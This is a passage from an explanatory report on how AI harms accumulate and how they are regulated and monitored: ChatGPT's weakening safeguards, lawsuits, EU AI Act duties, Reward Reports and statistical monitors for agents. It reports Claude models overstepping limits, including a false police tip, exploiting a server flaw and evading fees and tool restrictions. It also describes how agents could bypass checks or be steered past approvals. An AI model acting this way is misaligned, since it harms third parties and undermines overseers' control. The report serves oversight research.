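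In the statement, OpenAI also describes danger that may become visible only when several remarks are considered together. In its example, a person who has not slept for two nights feels invincible and enthusiastically says they can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might treat this as play and reinforce it by asking curious questions. OpenAI had separately acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The relevant remarks can also be in different chats, as when a person mentions suicide in one conversation and later opens a new one. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) noted that ChatGPT's ability to refer to earlier conversations makes it harder to apply safeguards consistently.

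OpenAI has since changed the model after working with more than 170 mental health experts, reducing replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. In 2026 it also gave ChatGPT short summaries of earlier safety concerns so that it could consider some of that history when responding. OpenAI found that safe responses on its default model improved by 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistaken summary could affect how ChatGPT treats someone later.

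OpenAI has also developed tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. In May 2026 it began letting adults name a person whom it may notify if its automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious concern (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). It had raised the idea more than eight months earlier, in the August statement.

### What the lawsuits allege

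The August statement referred to recent cases of people who had used ChatGPT during acute crises. In one lawsuit, the family of a teenager who died by suicide alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in conversations with him, six times as often as he did. The figures appear in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*.

Counting the mentions of suicide requires the whole conversation history, and the count suggests that the subject came up persistently. On its own, the count does not show how ChatGPT responded, because it would include both a reply that gives a crisis line's number and a reply that encourages suicide. A court would need to know what the messages said, in what order, and what else was happening in the teenager's life. OpenAI's general admission about long conversations makes the family's account more plausible, but it does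 not establish that the safeguards weakened in this case or that any weakening caused the death.

According to OpenAI, a California court has combined a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding, which is not a ruling on their merits. Such cases may also involve different kinds of failure. Dangerous advice can come in a single answer, while a delusion may grow over weeks of a chatbot agreeing with the user, so evidence of one would not prove the other.

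### A false tip that took two months to find

On 18 July 2026, during an automated test, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a form for tips. The model wrote that it might have information and remembered seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page did not describe a suspect. It left the name and contact fields empty.

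Anthropic's instructions had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the company's report, which acknowledged that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". This omission allowed the model to submit an invented tip to the police.

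Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say the company told them nine days later, on 7 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that Anthropic's own report gives 8 October. Anthropic found the tip during a review of the models' activity that it had begun in July, according to Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. No alarm had stopped the submission.

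The police website marked a false tip from Anthropic's Claude AI as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. The police department still called the delay "unacceptable" and noted that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026), an Associated Press story.

### One bad act and a wider pattern

The tip was a single bad act, not an example of cumulative harm. A reviewer who saw the completed form before the model sent it could have stopped it without any record of earlier actions. Anthropic took two months to look, but there is no sign that the harm grew in that time. The same delay would have done much more harm if the model had kept sending false tips until someone noticed.

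*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) groups Claude's actions into four categories: exploiting a software flaw on an outside server, submitting sensitive forms, reaching data behind a restriction or a fee, and getting around limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. One model ran commands on a university's server after it could not reach a tool it needed for a scientific analysis. Another queried a state agency's database without paying the fee.

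Anthropic describes most of these actions as "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction when it should stop. This is a disposition in Ghasemi and Crowley's sense because it appears across different tasks and models. Reviewers could have objected to many of the actions individually, but they had to compare cases to see that one habit probably lay behind them. A remedy has to address that habit, which blocking one website would not do.

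The police tip does not fit this explanation well. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal, though it says its view may change with further analysis. In a separate case, a model submitted forms on another government website when it should have stopped before that step. Failing to treat real forms as real may therefore be a separate pattern, but two published cases are too few to tell.

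Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also began changing its training and built tools that blocked every case in the report in tests. The developers already knew what the tools had to catch, so this result is reassuring mainly about known cases. The company conceded that alignment training, which is meant to give a model good values and habits, is not yet enough on its own.

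### From cases to rates

Anthropic considered all these actions much less severe than the incidents it had disclosed in July and September, in which models in cybersecurity tests reached outside systems. The search for those incidents shows how hard it is to estimate a rate from individual cases. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the search found four, or one for every 120 million transcripts.

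That figure is a poor measure of the risk. All four incidents occurred in tests from the same outside partner. Anthropic had told the models in those tests that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Models in ordinary conversations had no comparable opportunity, so counting those transcripts makes the incidents look rarer than they were under the conditions that produced them. A more useful rate would divide the incidents by the number of test runs with the same error. That rate would still need a clear definition of an incident, because one of the four models attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, which could count as one incident or four.

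Published cases are also a selected group, because they include only failures that someone found and that a company chose, or came under pressure, to disclose. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an organisation that works on AI oversight, welcomed Anthropic's disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification. A company that searches its records thoroughly may have more incidents to publish than one that hardly looks, so the number of reports does not show which companies are safer.

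We lack figures for the share of risky messages that ChatGPT handles badly at different points in a long conversation, such as the tenth message and the hundredth. An assessor could estimate this share from a random sample of conversations that reach each length. People in distress may be more likely to have the longest conversations, so the assessor would also have to compare messages of similar severity before attributing any difference to length.

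## What laws, standards and documentation require over a system's life

OpenAI and Anthropic largely decided for themselves what to measure after release and what to publish about it. Laws and standards could require developers to look for harm that builds up over time. Stewart argues that the best-known frameworks focus on single actions, but their texts only partly support this. The EU's AI Act contains several duties that last for a system's whole life, including one about feedback loops, although most do not apply yet and none specifies how to measure accumulated harm.

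A duty to keep checking a system differs from a duty to measure patterns across its decisions. A developer who runs the same thousand test questions every month is repeating an evaluation of single decisions. This can reveal drift in how the system answers those questions, but not that one patient has received three prescriptions for the same painkiller. Detecting that requires calculating a quantity for the whole sequence of decisions, such as each patient's total supply over a month.

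### Stewart's comparison of four frameworks

Stewart identifies four features of an AI agent that need oversight but are not actions: its plans, its delegation of tasks to other programs, its memory and its trajectory. Stewart then rates how far four frameworks cover them: the EU AI Act, a binding law; the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US standards agency NIST; ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage their AI systems; and model cards, short documents in which developers describe trained models.

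| Framework | Plans | Delegation | Memory | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Absent | Absent | Partial | Partial |
| NIST framework | Absent | Partial | Partial | Absent |
| ISO 42001 | Absent | Partial | Absent | Absent |
| Model cards | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Stewart does not explain the ratings one by one. The only part of the EU Act Stewart quotes is on human oversight, which calls for people to "duly monitor" a high-risk system's operation, and Stewart takes this to mean understanding separate outputs. The paper does not discuss the Act's provisions on feedback loops or on monitoring after release, which are the best evidence against its claim. The claim is also more modest than the table suggests, because Stewart argues only that the frameworks' requirements do not address the oversight of trajectories. Stewart accepts that the people who wrote them may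 not deny that trajectories can do harm.

Stewart's own proposals are most detailed on agents' memory. Users should be able to see what an agent has stored and inferred about them, and the agent should tell them when its memory has influenced an answer. They should also be able to delete a memory along with any inferences drawn from it, and the agent should not be able to infer the deleted fact again from what remains. Stewart rates the first proposal as the most feasible and the last as the least. EU data protection law gives people a right to erasure, but Stewart points out that it does not prevent an agent from inferring the erased fact again.

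These proposals would let users see an assistant's private notes, but users would still have to recognise which notes are dangerous. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, users would probably have thought the agent's note about skipping confirmation was accurate, since it recorded their own request.

### Which systems the EU Act covers, and from when

The Act defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" (quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*). The word "may" means that the definition also covers frozen models. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include systems for listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams, and safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and some fall on the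 deployer, the organisation that uses it.

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Systems already on the market before those dates come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The regulation leaves open whether gradual learning counts as a change of design. If it does not, a recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 could retrain on its own decisions for years without being subject to the duty on feedback loops.

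Companion chatbots, social media recommenders and pricing software are generally not on the high-risk list, although they account for much of the field evidence on cumulative harm. Some other rules do apply to them. Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities, and the accompanying Recital 29 explicitly includes harms "accumulated over time". The ban applies only when manipulation or exploitation has caused significant harm, so it might never cover a sympathetic chatbot that slowly displaces a user's friends. Separately, the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess systemic risks every year, including those from their recommenders.

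### Duties on risk management, records and feedback loops

Article 9 of the Act, reproduced in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk continuously throughout a system's life, including risks that appear in data collected after release. Providers must also test the system against measures and probability thresholds that they set beforehand. A provider could adopt a violation budget by setting a threshold for everything the system does to one person in a year, but Article 9 does not require this, and the provider could instead set a threshold for each decision.

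Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. Measuring any pattern requires these logs, but the minimum time for keeping them is only six months. If a recruitment system's effect took a year to appear, like the one Assad and colleagues found at German petrol stations, it would be hard to trace from logs kept for only six months.

Article 15 comes closest to contradicting Stewart. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15*, providers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release must remove, or at least minimise, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. This requirement concerns a pattern, although the text does not use that word, because a feedback loop is a relation between an output and a later input. Providers could not meet it by reading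 outputs one at a time.

The duty does not cover some of the loops in earlier examples. A lender with a fixed rule can lower borrowers' credit scores and then refuse them because of those scores, but its system does not continue to learn. If patients discover that the word "urgent" gets them an earlier appointment, their messages change, but the assistant's outputs need not be biased in the usual sense. An agent that writes notes to itself is a borderline case. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 128* describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits such an agent well, but no court has yet had to decide the question.

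Article 15 is also weak on measurement. Providers must declare their system's accuracy in its instructions for use, while the Commission is to "encourage" the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sets out legal and technical problems that those methods must address. Declared accuracy could even improve as harm builds up, as accuracy did in one of Valdrighi and colleagues' lending simulations.

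*Article 15*, a compliance aid from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, begins with yes-or-no questions, including whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy, error rates and limits, and whether it has completed and recorded robustness tests. A provider could answer yes to both with results from a single week before release.

The 2026 amendment makes bias easier to measure. Calculating whether a hiring process disadvantages an ethnic group requires knowing which applicants belong to it, and EU law restricts the use of such data. The new Article 4a, in the text on EUR-Lex, lets deployers as well as providers use this data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". The part that extends this permission to deployers does not require them to look for bias.

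Its safeguards could also hinder long-term measurement. Companies must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first, so they may be unable to check whether the bias returns. They also must not share the data with anyone else, so if three companies supply the three stages of a hiring process, they cannot pool applicants' ethnic data to calculate the overall ratio. They might still be able to exchange totals for each group if nobody could identify an individual from them.

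### When a changed system counts as a new one

Under the Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", such as a change of intended purpose or an unplanned change that may affect its compliance. According to the wording in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as a substantial modification if the provider had already determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

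This exception can let harm accumulate if the provider compares each new version only with the previous one. Suppose a recruitment tool passes its assessment with a selection ratio of 0.92 between two groups, and monthly retraining lowers the ratio by 0.015. Under a plan that allows a change of up to 0.02 from the previous version, every update would pass, and after nine months the ratio would be 0.785. A plan that allows a change of up to 0.05 from the version first assessed would limit the total change, and the fourth update would fail.

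CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) uses a similar recruitment tool to show how unclear the boundary is. CERRE is a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, though the paper gives only its author's views. In the paper's main example, an employer starts using the tool to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, which together are probably a substantial modification. It is harder to classify a change to the scoring weights through the vendor's settings menu, the vendor's replacement of the underlying language model with a newer one, or routine retraining on the latest twelve months of applications, which may slightly change how the tool performs for different groups.

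Providers can avoid some later assessments by including more future changes in the first one. But the more changes they include, the more safety depends on limits they chose before anyone had used the system.

CERRE's hospital example shows how a system can become less safe without anyone changing it. Four vendors supply AI systems for surgical patients. The first system predicts each patient's risk before the operation, and the second uses that score to advise on anaesthesia. The third watches for deterioration on the ward, with more sensitive alarms for patients with high scores, and the fourth uses the third's warnings to help allocate beds. Each system has passed its own assessment. The first vendor then releases a planned update that makes its scores more accurate for elderly patients.

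Suppose, using invented figures, the update moves 100 patients from the high-risk group to the low-risk group, and ten of them will deteriorate. If the ward system catches 95% of deteriorations with its sensitive alarms and 80% with its ordinary ones, the expected number it misses among these patients rises from 0.5 to 2. The update is probably not a substantial modification, and the ward system has not changed. An assessor would have to test the four systems together to find the problem.

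The amended Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. This may not help when a hospital has connected four separate products itself, because the first vendor may not know that the ward system uses its score.

A further difficulty is that general-purpose assistants usually have no first assessment to serve as a baseline. A company that builds a CV-screening tool from one becomes the provider of a high-risk system. But staff may also start asking an ordinary office assistant to compare candidates, and an assistant that plans and uses tools may start doing such work without anyone having chosen that use. CERRE finds the Act's rule poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. The 2026 amendment mentions "Agentic AI"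 and systems that learn from their environment only in a list of codes for the kinds of system an assessment body is qualified to examine.

The United States has a similar arrangement for medical devices. Since a 2022 change in the law, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve future updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In guidance from December 2024, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The assessment should cover how the changes affect one another and what they do together, but this is the accumulated effect of a series of versions, not of a series of decisions about one patient. To learn whether small dosing errors add up over months, a manufacturer would have to follow patients for that long.

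### Monitoring after release

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release. They have to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, and use it to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 72*). Where relevant, they also have to analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which would apply to the hospital in CERRE's example. A recital to the Act describes monitoring as key to dealing with risks from systems that continue to learn (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

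Article 72 does not expressly require one method of evaluation over another. The provider of a recruitment tool could read it as a duty to repeat the original tests, for example by checking the accuracy of 500 decisions every quarter. Or it could follow a group of applicants through every stage and calculate the overall ratio. But providers must keep evaluating compliance with Article 15, so the provider of a system that continues to learn would struggle to justify a plan that could not detect a feedback loop. The case for requiring the second method is weaker if a system does not learn after release.

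Providers also depend on what deployers tell them. A vendor may receive error reports from a hundred employers but have no record linking one applicant's results across them. Police forces do not have to share operational data if disclosing it could jeopardise criminal proceedings, so providers could miss some of the evidence about how patrols and recorded crime affect each other.

The Commission was supposed to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by 2 February 2026. The amendment on EUR-Lex replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, to give providers more flexibility. As a result, two providers of similar systems may measure different things, which would make it harder for an authority to compare them. The amendment did not postpone Article 72, but the article applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems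 as high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

### Voluntary frameworks in the United States and Singapore

NIST's framework, published in January 2023, groups its advice under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It notes that some risks may be latent at first and increase as AI systems adapt and evolve. It advises organisations to track unanticipated and emergent risks, monitor systems in use, and collect reports from the people affected. Stewart's rating of "absent" for trajectories therefore seems too harsh where drift changes the trajectory. The rating is fairer for a sequence of acceptable actions by an unchanged agent, because NIST leaves each organisation to decide what to measure, and a company could follow the framework carefully while counting only errors in single outputs.

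ISO 42001 requires organisations seeking certification to decide what to monitor, how and when, and to assess how their AI systems affect people and society. A certificate shows that an organisation has such a process. Certified organisations may choose different measures, and the standard does not require them to calculate anything over a whole trajectory.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026, specifically to cover systems that plan and act. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, require human approval at significant checkpoints, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and inform and train users. Limits on access constrain a whole trajectory without anyone having to measure it. For example, an agent with no means of sending email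 cannot leak records that way, whatever it has read earlier.

Human approval usually checks one action, and its value depends on what the reviewer sees. Kaptein and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that sells controls for AI agents, warn that agents can generate more approval requests than people can meaningfully review. Earlier steps may already contain a violation by the time a request arrives, and an attacker can lead an agent to the checkpoint through steps that each look harmless. The researchers still consider approval useful if the organisation chooses carefully when to ask for it and shows the reviewer the relevant history.

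### Model cards and Reward Reports

Model cards, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, describe a model's training data, intended uses and test results, often with separate results for different groups of people. They help people decide whether to adopt a model, but they describe it at one moment, and Stewart found nothing in the format on memory, plans, delegation or trajectories.

Gilbert and colleagues argue that issuing a new card after each update would not be enough, for several reasons. A series of cards describes each version but not how the updates affect people over time. Cards also leave out why the designers chose a particular way of learning, what they expected from it and what evidence would change their minds. And the model can change while its interface stays the same, so users may not know which card applies.

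Their alternative, the Reward Report, is a six-part document that developers keep revising for as long as a system is in use. The researchers corresponded with the designers of Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, then filled in an example report for it. Meta released the chatbot in August 2022 and intended it to improve with feedback from its users.

| Part | What the developer records | BlenderBot 3 |
|---|---|---|
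| System details | Who runs the system, and since when | Meta AI; training began in June 2022 |
| Optimisation intent | Goals, what earns reward, what else to watch, known failures | Good conversation, learning from feedback and safety, with no settled priority |
| Institutional interface | Who is affected, and how they can object | Users could see the searches and memories behind a message, but could object only by voting it down or leaving feedback |
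| Implementation | Reward, data, algorithms and retraining | Users' conversations would feed later training; no schedule given |
| Evaluation | Tests before and after release, and how far to trust them | Short chats with paid testers, safety tests and user votes |
| System maintenance | Dates for review, events that trigger one, and a log of changes | No dates or triggers; no updates by January 2023 |

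Much of the evaluation part could have appeared in a model card. For example, paid testers judged the largest version of BlenderBot 3 knowledgeable 46.4% of the time, compared with 22.9% for its predecessor. The Reward Report also gives reasons to doubt that such results predict what happens in use. The testers' conversations had only 15 messages, far fewer than many real ones. This difference matters because safeguards can weaken in long conversations, as OpenAI later admitted.

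The report also raises doubts about the feedback meant to improve the chatbot. Users approved of about 4% of its messages and marked 1.15% as off topic and 1.1% as nonsensical or incorrect. Other complaints were rarer, so at least nine messages in ten received no rating. If people rate only the best and worst replies, training on their ratings would teach the model little about the rest, and a slow decline in ordinary replies might not show up in the ratings.

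The log, which is the last part of a Reward Report, most distinguishes it from a model card because it links each change to the evidence that prompted it. The log for BlenderBot 3 contained almost nothing. Meta had not disclosed how often it would retrain the model or what would prompt a review. The researchers suggested that a public scandal might prompt one, but waiting for a scandal is a poor way to catch harm that builds up gradually.

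A second example shows a log in use in a hypothetical deployment. An AI system manages traffic near a motorway exit in California by sending advice to self-driving cars. The designers find that the stretch of road they modelled was too short and extend it from 500 to 800 metres. Later entries record new oversight measures and responses to complaints from people affected. The example shows how a developer could record effects that the first specification left out, but not whether busy companies would keep such a log honestly.

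A Reward Report for ChatGPT might have helped with the sycophantic update of April 2025. OpenAI would have had to record that it was adding users' ratings to the reward, list known failures of that approach, and explain which other measures it would watch. Doing so might have drawn attention to the lack of a test for sycophancy. But the format has no pass mark, so a company could write that it was not measuring sycophancy and release the update anyway.

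There is little sign that developers have taken up Reward Reports. Gilbert and colleagues set up a public collection open to contributions, and published examples for a game-playing system and a film recommender as well as the two above. The project page has no adoption figures. It still describes one member as about to join a company for the summer of 2021, which is weak evidence that the project is no longer active.

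The EU AI Act may achieve part of the same purpose. Once its high-risk rules apply, a provider's technical documentation will have to include its monitoring plan and any planned changes to the system, both of which belong in a Reward Report. But the Act requires this documentation for authorities and assessment bodies, not the public, so outside researchers may still have no log of changes to compare with what happened to users.

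## Methods for monitoring behaviour over time

A monitor is a person, procedure or program that watches a system in use and raises an alarm or intervenes. A log of an agent's actions is useful only if a monitor can tell from it when to act. The EU AI Act largely lets providers choose their monitoring methods. Researchers have proposed methods ranging from counting harms to blocking forbidden sequences of actions, and have so far tested them mostly on simulated or recorded tasks.

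### A running score of the evidence

Suppose the medical practice tolerates a booking error in 1% of its assistant's decisions and wants to know if the rate has risen to 3%. If it runs a standard significance test every week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm grows with every test. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulates a school study in which officials look at the results after every ten pupils and stop as soon as they seem significant. With 100 looks, 37.6% of the simulated studies found an effect that did not exist.

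The practice could wait for a fixed number of decisions before it tests anything, but patients would bear the errors in the meantime. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), a textbook by Ramdas and Wang, describes methods that let an observer stop at any moment. They keep a running score of the evidence, which starts at 1. After each decision, the monitor multiplies the score by the probability of what happened if the error rate is 3%, divided by its probability if the rate is 1%:

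error: 0.03 / 0.01 = 3

no error: 0.97 / 0.99 ≈ 0.98

The alarm sounds when the score reaches 20. Five errors in 100 decisions give a score of 3⁵ × (0.97/0.99)⁹⁵, or about 35, while four give about 11 and three about 3.7. Timing also matters, since three errors are enough to trigger the alarm if they all come within the first 17 decisions.

The score works like a gambler's money in a fair game. If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99) = 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. If it had more than a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20, a gambler who stopped at that point would make a profit on average, which is impossible in a fair game. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) explains the general result, Ville's inequality, which caps the chance of ever reaching a score of c at 1/c. The practice can therefore check the score after every decision for as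 long as it likes, and its chance of a false alarm stays at or below 5%.

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* points out that, for any sample size fixed in advance, a test with this freedom cannot be better at finding a real effect than the best test designed for that size. If the true rate is 3%, the score takes at least 228 decisions on average to reach 20, by which time the assistant has made about seven errors. At 2%, it takes at least 1,500. Below about 1.8%, the score tends to fall, so the alarm may never sound even if the rate is well above the tolerated 1%. To catch smaller increases, the practice would have to test 1% against a closer rate, such as 1.5%, and wait longer for a result.

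A good record also delays the alarm. After 1,000 decisions at a 1% error rate, the score has typically fallen to about 0.0001. If the rate then jumps to 3%, the monitor needs about 930 more decisions to raise the alarm, because the score must first climb back to 1. Detectors designed to catch changes avoid this delay by, in effect, restarting the score whenever it drops below 1. But a detector that keeps restarting will eventually give a false alarm, so its designers can control only the average time before that happens.

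### When errors arrive together

The 5% guarantee assumes that the chance of an error is at most 1% at every decision, whatever happened before. Suppose instead that errors come in bursts of five, with one burst in every 500 decisions on average. The long-run rate is still 1%, but any burst within the first 120 or so decisions sets off the alarm, and the chance of that is about 21%. Clustered failures like those METR found in its repeated runs could therefore raise the false alarm rate well above 5%.

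Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested a more elaborate monitor of this type on five streams of real data, including weather, traffic and electricity use. The monitor tracked a program that corrected the forecasts of three AI models, and each alarm made the program adapt faster. All 135 runs produced an alarm, whereas at most about 7 should have if the data had met the method's assumption. On artificial data that met the assumption, the same code raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs.

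Some of the alarms on real data may have reflected real changes, since the weather may not have been stable. But Han and Qu also tested the complete system on artificial data with no drift, and it still raised alarms in all 60 runs. The correcting program's adjustments had made each reading depend on earlier ones. A learning agent creates the same difficulty when it changes in response to the results being monitored.

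During one disturbance in the weather data, repeated alarms also kept the program adapting too aggressively, and the peak error for one of the models was about 12 times what it would have been without the monitor. Limiting the influence of extreme readings worked better and needed no statistical guarantee. Before relying on such a monitor, a developer should count how many alarms it raises on ordinary data from the deployment and test what happens after a false alarm, particularly if alarms trigger retraining.

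### Estimating harm from a few checked cases

Keeping a running score requires knowing which decisions did harm, and finding out usually takes a person's time. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) showed how to track a model's average error rate from checked cases while ignoring harmless changes in the data. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to systems for which people can check only a few cases.

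An AI judge labels a large sample of decisions, people label a small one, and the judge labels the small sample as well. The difference between the two sets of labels on the small sample shows how far off the judge is:

estimated harm rate = judge's rate on the large sample + (people's rate − judge's rate on the small sample)

Suppose the judge finds harm in 4% of 1,500 replies. On another 100 replies, people find harm in 6% and the judge in 3%. Adding this 3-point difference to the judge's original 4% gives an estimated harm rate of 7%. The monitor averages these estimates from the start of deployment and subtracts a margin for uncertainty that remains valid however often anyone checks the results. It raises an alarm if the result exceeds the rate measured before release by more than a stated tolerance.

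The false-alarm guarantee holds even if the judge is inaccurate, but a poor judge makes the estimates noisier, which widens the margin and delays the alarm. In one experiment, a language model answered questions that became harder after step 200, and at each step the monitor received one correct label and 15 labels from a judge. The model's average error passed the limit at step 280. The alarm sounded at around step 500, compared with around step 530 when the monitor used only the correct labels. The average alarm time varied with the judge, from about step 450 for GPT-4.1 to about step 509 for a small model. In an image task, the error passed the limit at step 600 and the alarms came at about steps 760 and 800, while a method that used no correct labels raised no alarm.

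The judge's labels therefore saved 30 or 40 steps out of a delay of around 200. Zhang and colleagues also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm in their standard setting, and a stricter false-alarm limit would have lengthened the delay. Averaging from the start also lengthens the delay when a system goes wrong late. Suppose the harm limit is 3%, and the harm rate is 1% for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 5%. The running average does not pass the limit for another 1,000 steps, even if the monitor has the true outcome of every step. A developer who expects gradual drift could average over the last few months instead, but would need a new guarantee for that version.

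The small sample must also come from the same mix of decisions as the large one. Ratings that users volunteer do not meet this requirement, because users who rate replies differ from those who do not.

### Raising an alarm during a conversation

Some harm happens too quickly for a monitor that works across thousands of decisions to catch. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors that follow a single output or conversation so that an unsafe one can be stopped before it ends. A second model, the verifier, rates how safe the conversation looks after each turn. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this rating falls below a threshold.

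To choose the threshold, the developer collects past conversations that people have labelled safe or unsafe. With 99 safe conversations and a 5% limit on false alarms, the simplest version of the method picks the highest threshold that would have flagged at most four of them. The limit applies to whole conversations, not single turns, so it already accounts for checking each conversation repeatedly. It holds on average if future conversations resemble the labelled ones. A set of short conversations would be a poor guide to long ones, where ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken.

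Schirmer and colleagues compared this simple rule with *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025), which turns a verifier's ratings into a running score of evidence. E-valuator uses past runs to estimate, at each step, how likely a task is to fail given the ratings so far. It then divides the current odds of failure by the usual odds to get the score. If 20% of tasks usually fail, the usual odds are 0.25. Ratings that raise the chance of failure to 80% raise the odds to 4, which gives a score of 16. The theoretical alarm level for a 5% limit is again 20, and an 84% chance of failure would exceed it.

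Because the learned odds are only estimates, Sadhuka and colleagues recommend setting the alarm level from past successful runs instead. Being 95% confident that false alarms stay below 5% takes at least 59 such runs, and a 1% limit takes 299. With fewer runs, the monitor never raises an alarm. Across six datasets and three agents, E-valuator controlled false alarms better and caught more failures than using the verifier's ratings directly. But a failure here meant a wrong final answer, and an agent can do harm while completing a task correctly.

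In the comparison by Schirmer and colleagues, neither method was always better. The simple threshold flagged wrong solutions to maths problems about halfway through the text. E-valuator caught more of them, but much later. In conversations where people tried to provoke harmful replies, one version of E-valuator caught the most. The choice of verifier mattered more than the choice of statistical method. A verifier trained for the task caught nearly all the harmful outputs in its dataset, while a general safety model caught fewer than 80% in the provoked conversations. On the maths problems, with a false-alarm limit of about 30%, a specialised verifier caught over 90% of failures, while a monitor relying on the model's own confidence caught about half.

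A guarantee about false alarms gives little assurance that a monitor will catch harm. If the verifier does not detect the harm in a series of sympathetic replies that gradually isolate someone, no threshold will make the monitor reliable.

### Rules on sequences of actions

For breaches that are easy to define in advance, a monitor needs rules more than statistics. Kaptein and colleagues describe one such breach, in which an agent reads confidential data and then emails it outside the organisation. In their design, a separate program checks every proposed action against the agent's path so far and returns a probability that the action would break a rule. The program can then block the email or ask a person to approve it.

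Kaptein and colleagues explain why common safeguards would not reliably stop an agent from leaking information it has read. An instruction in the prompt makes a leak less likely but cannot prevent it. A content filter can find a social security number in an email, but it has no record of what the agent read an hour earlier. An agent that can write code could bypass checks inside its own code by creating a new function that sends email without using the checked tool. The monitor therefore has to run outside the agent and control every route to the outside world.

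The example also shows how such rules produce false alarms. If an agent reads one confidential record in the morning, a simple rule will flag every external email for the rest of the day, including unrelated ones. The organisation can reset the rule after each task, but an agent with a memory may carry the information into the next one. Kaptein and colleagues, two of whom have a commercial interest in such controls, report no experiments, so their paper does not show how often the rules would catch a leak or interrupt ordinary work.

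### Judging whole trajectories and single steps

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, tested a monitor based on much the same idea. It tracks the most sensitive data an agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone, then uses fixed rules to assign one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". The researchers ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office tasks and counted how often it moved from one level to another. The monitor uses these counts to estimate the probability of a violation within the next five steps, and intervenes when that probability is too high. An agent at the second-lowest level had an 85% chance of a violation if it was doing research and communication, but less than 5% if it was debugging code or administering a computer system.

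They compared the monitor with simpler ones on 72 runs, of which 38 contained a violation.

| Monitor | Violations caught | Safe runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
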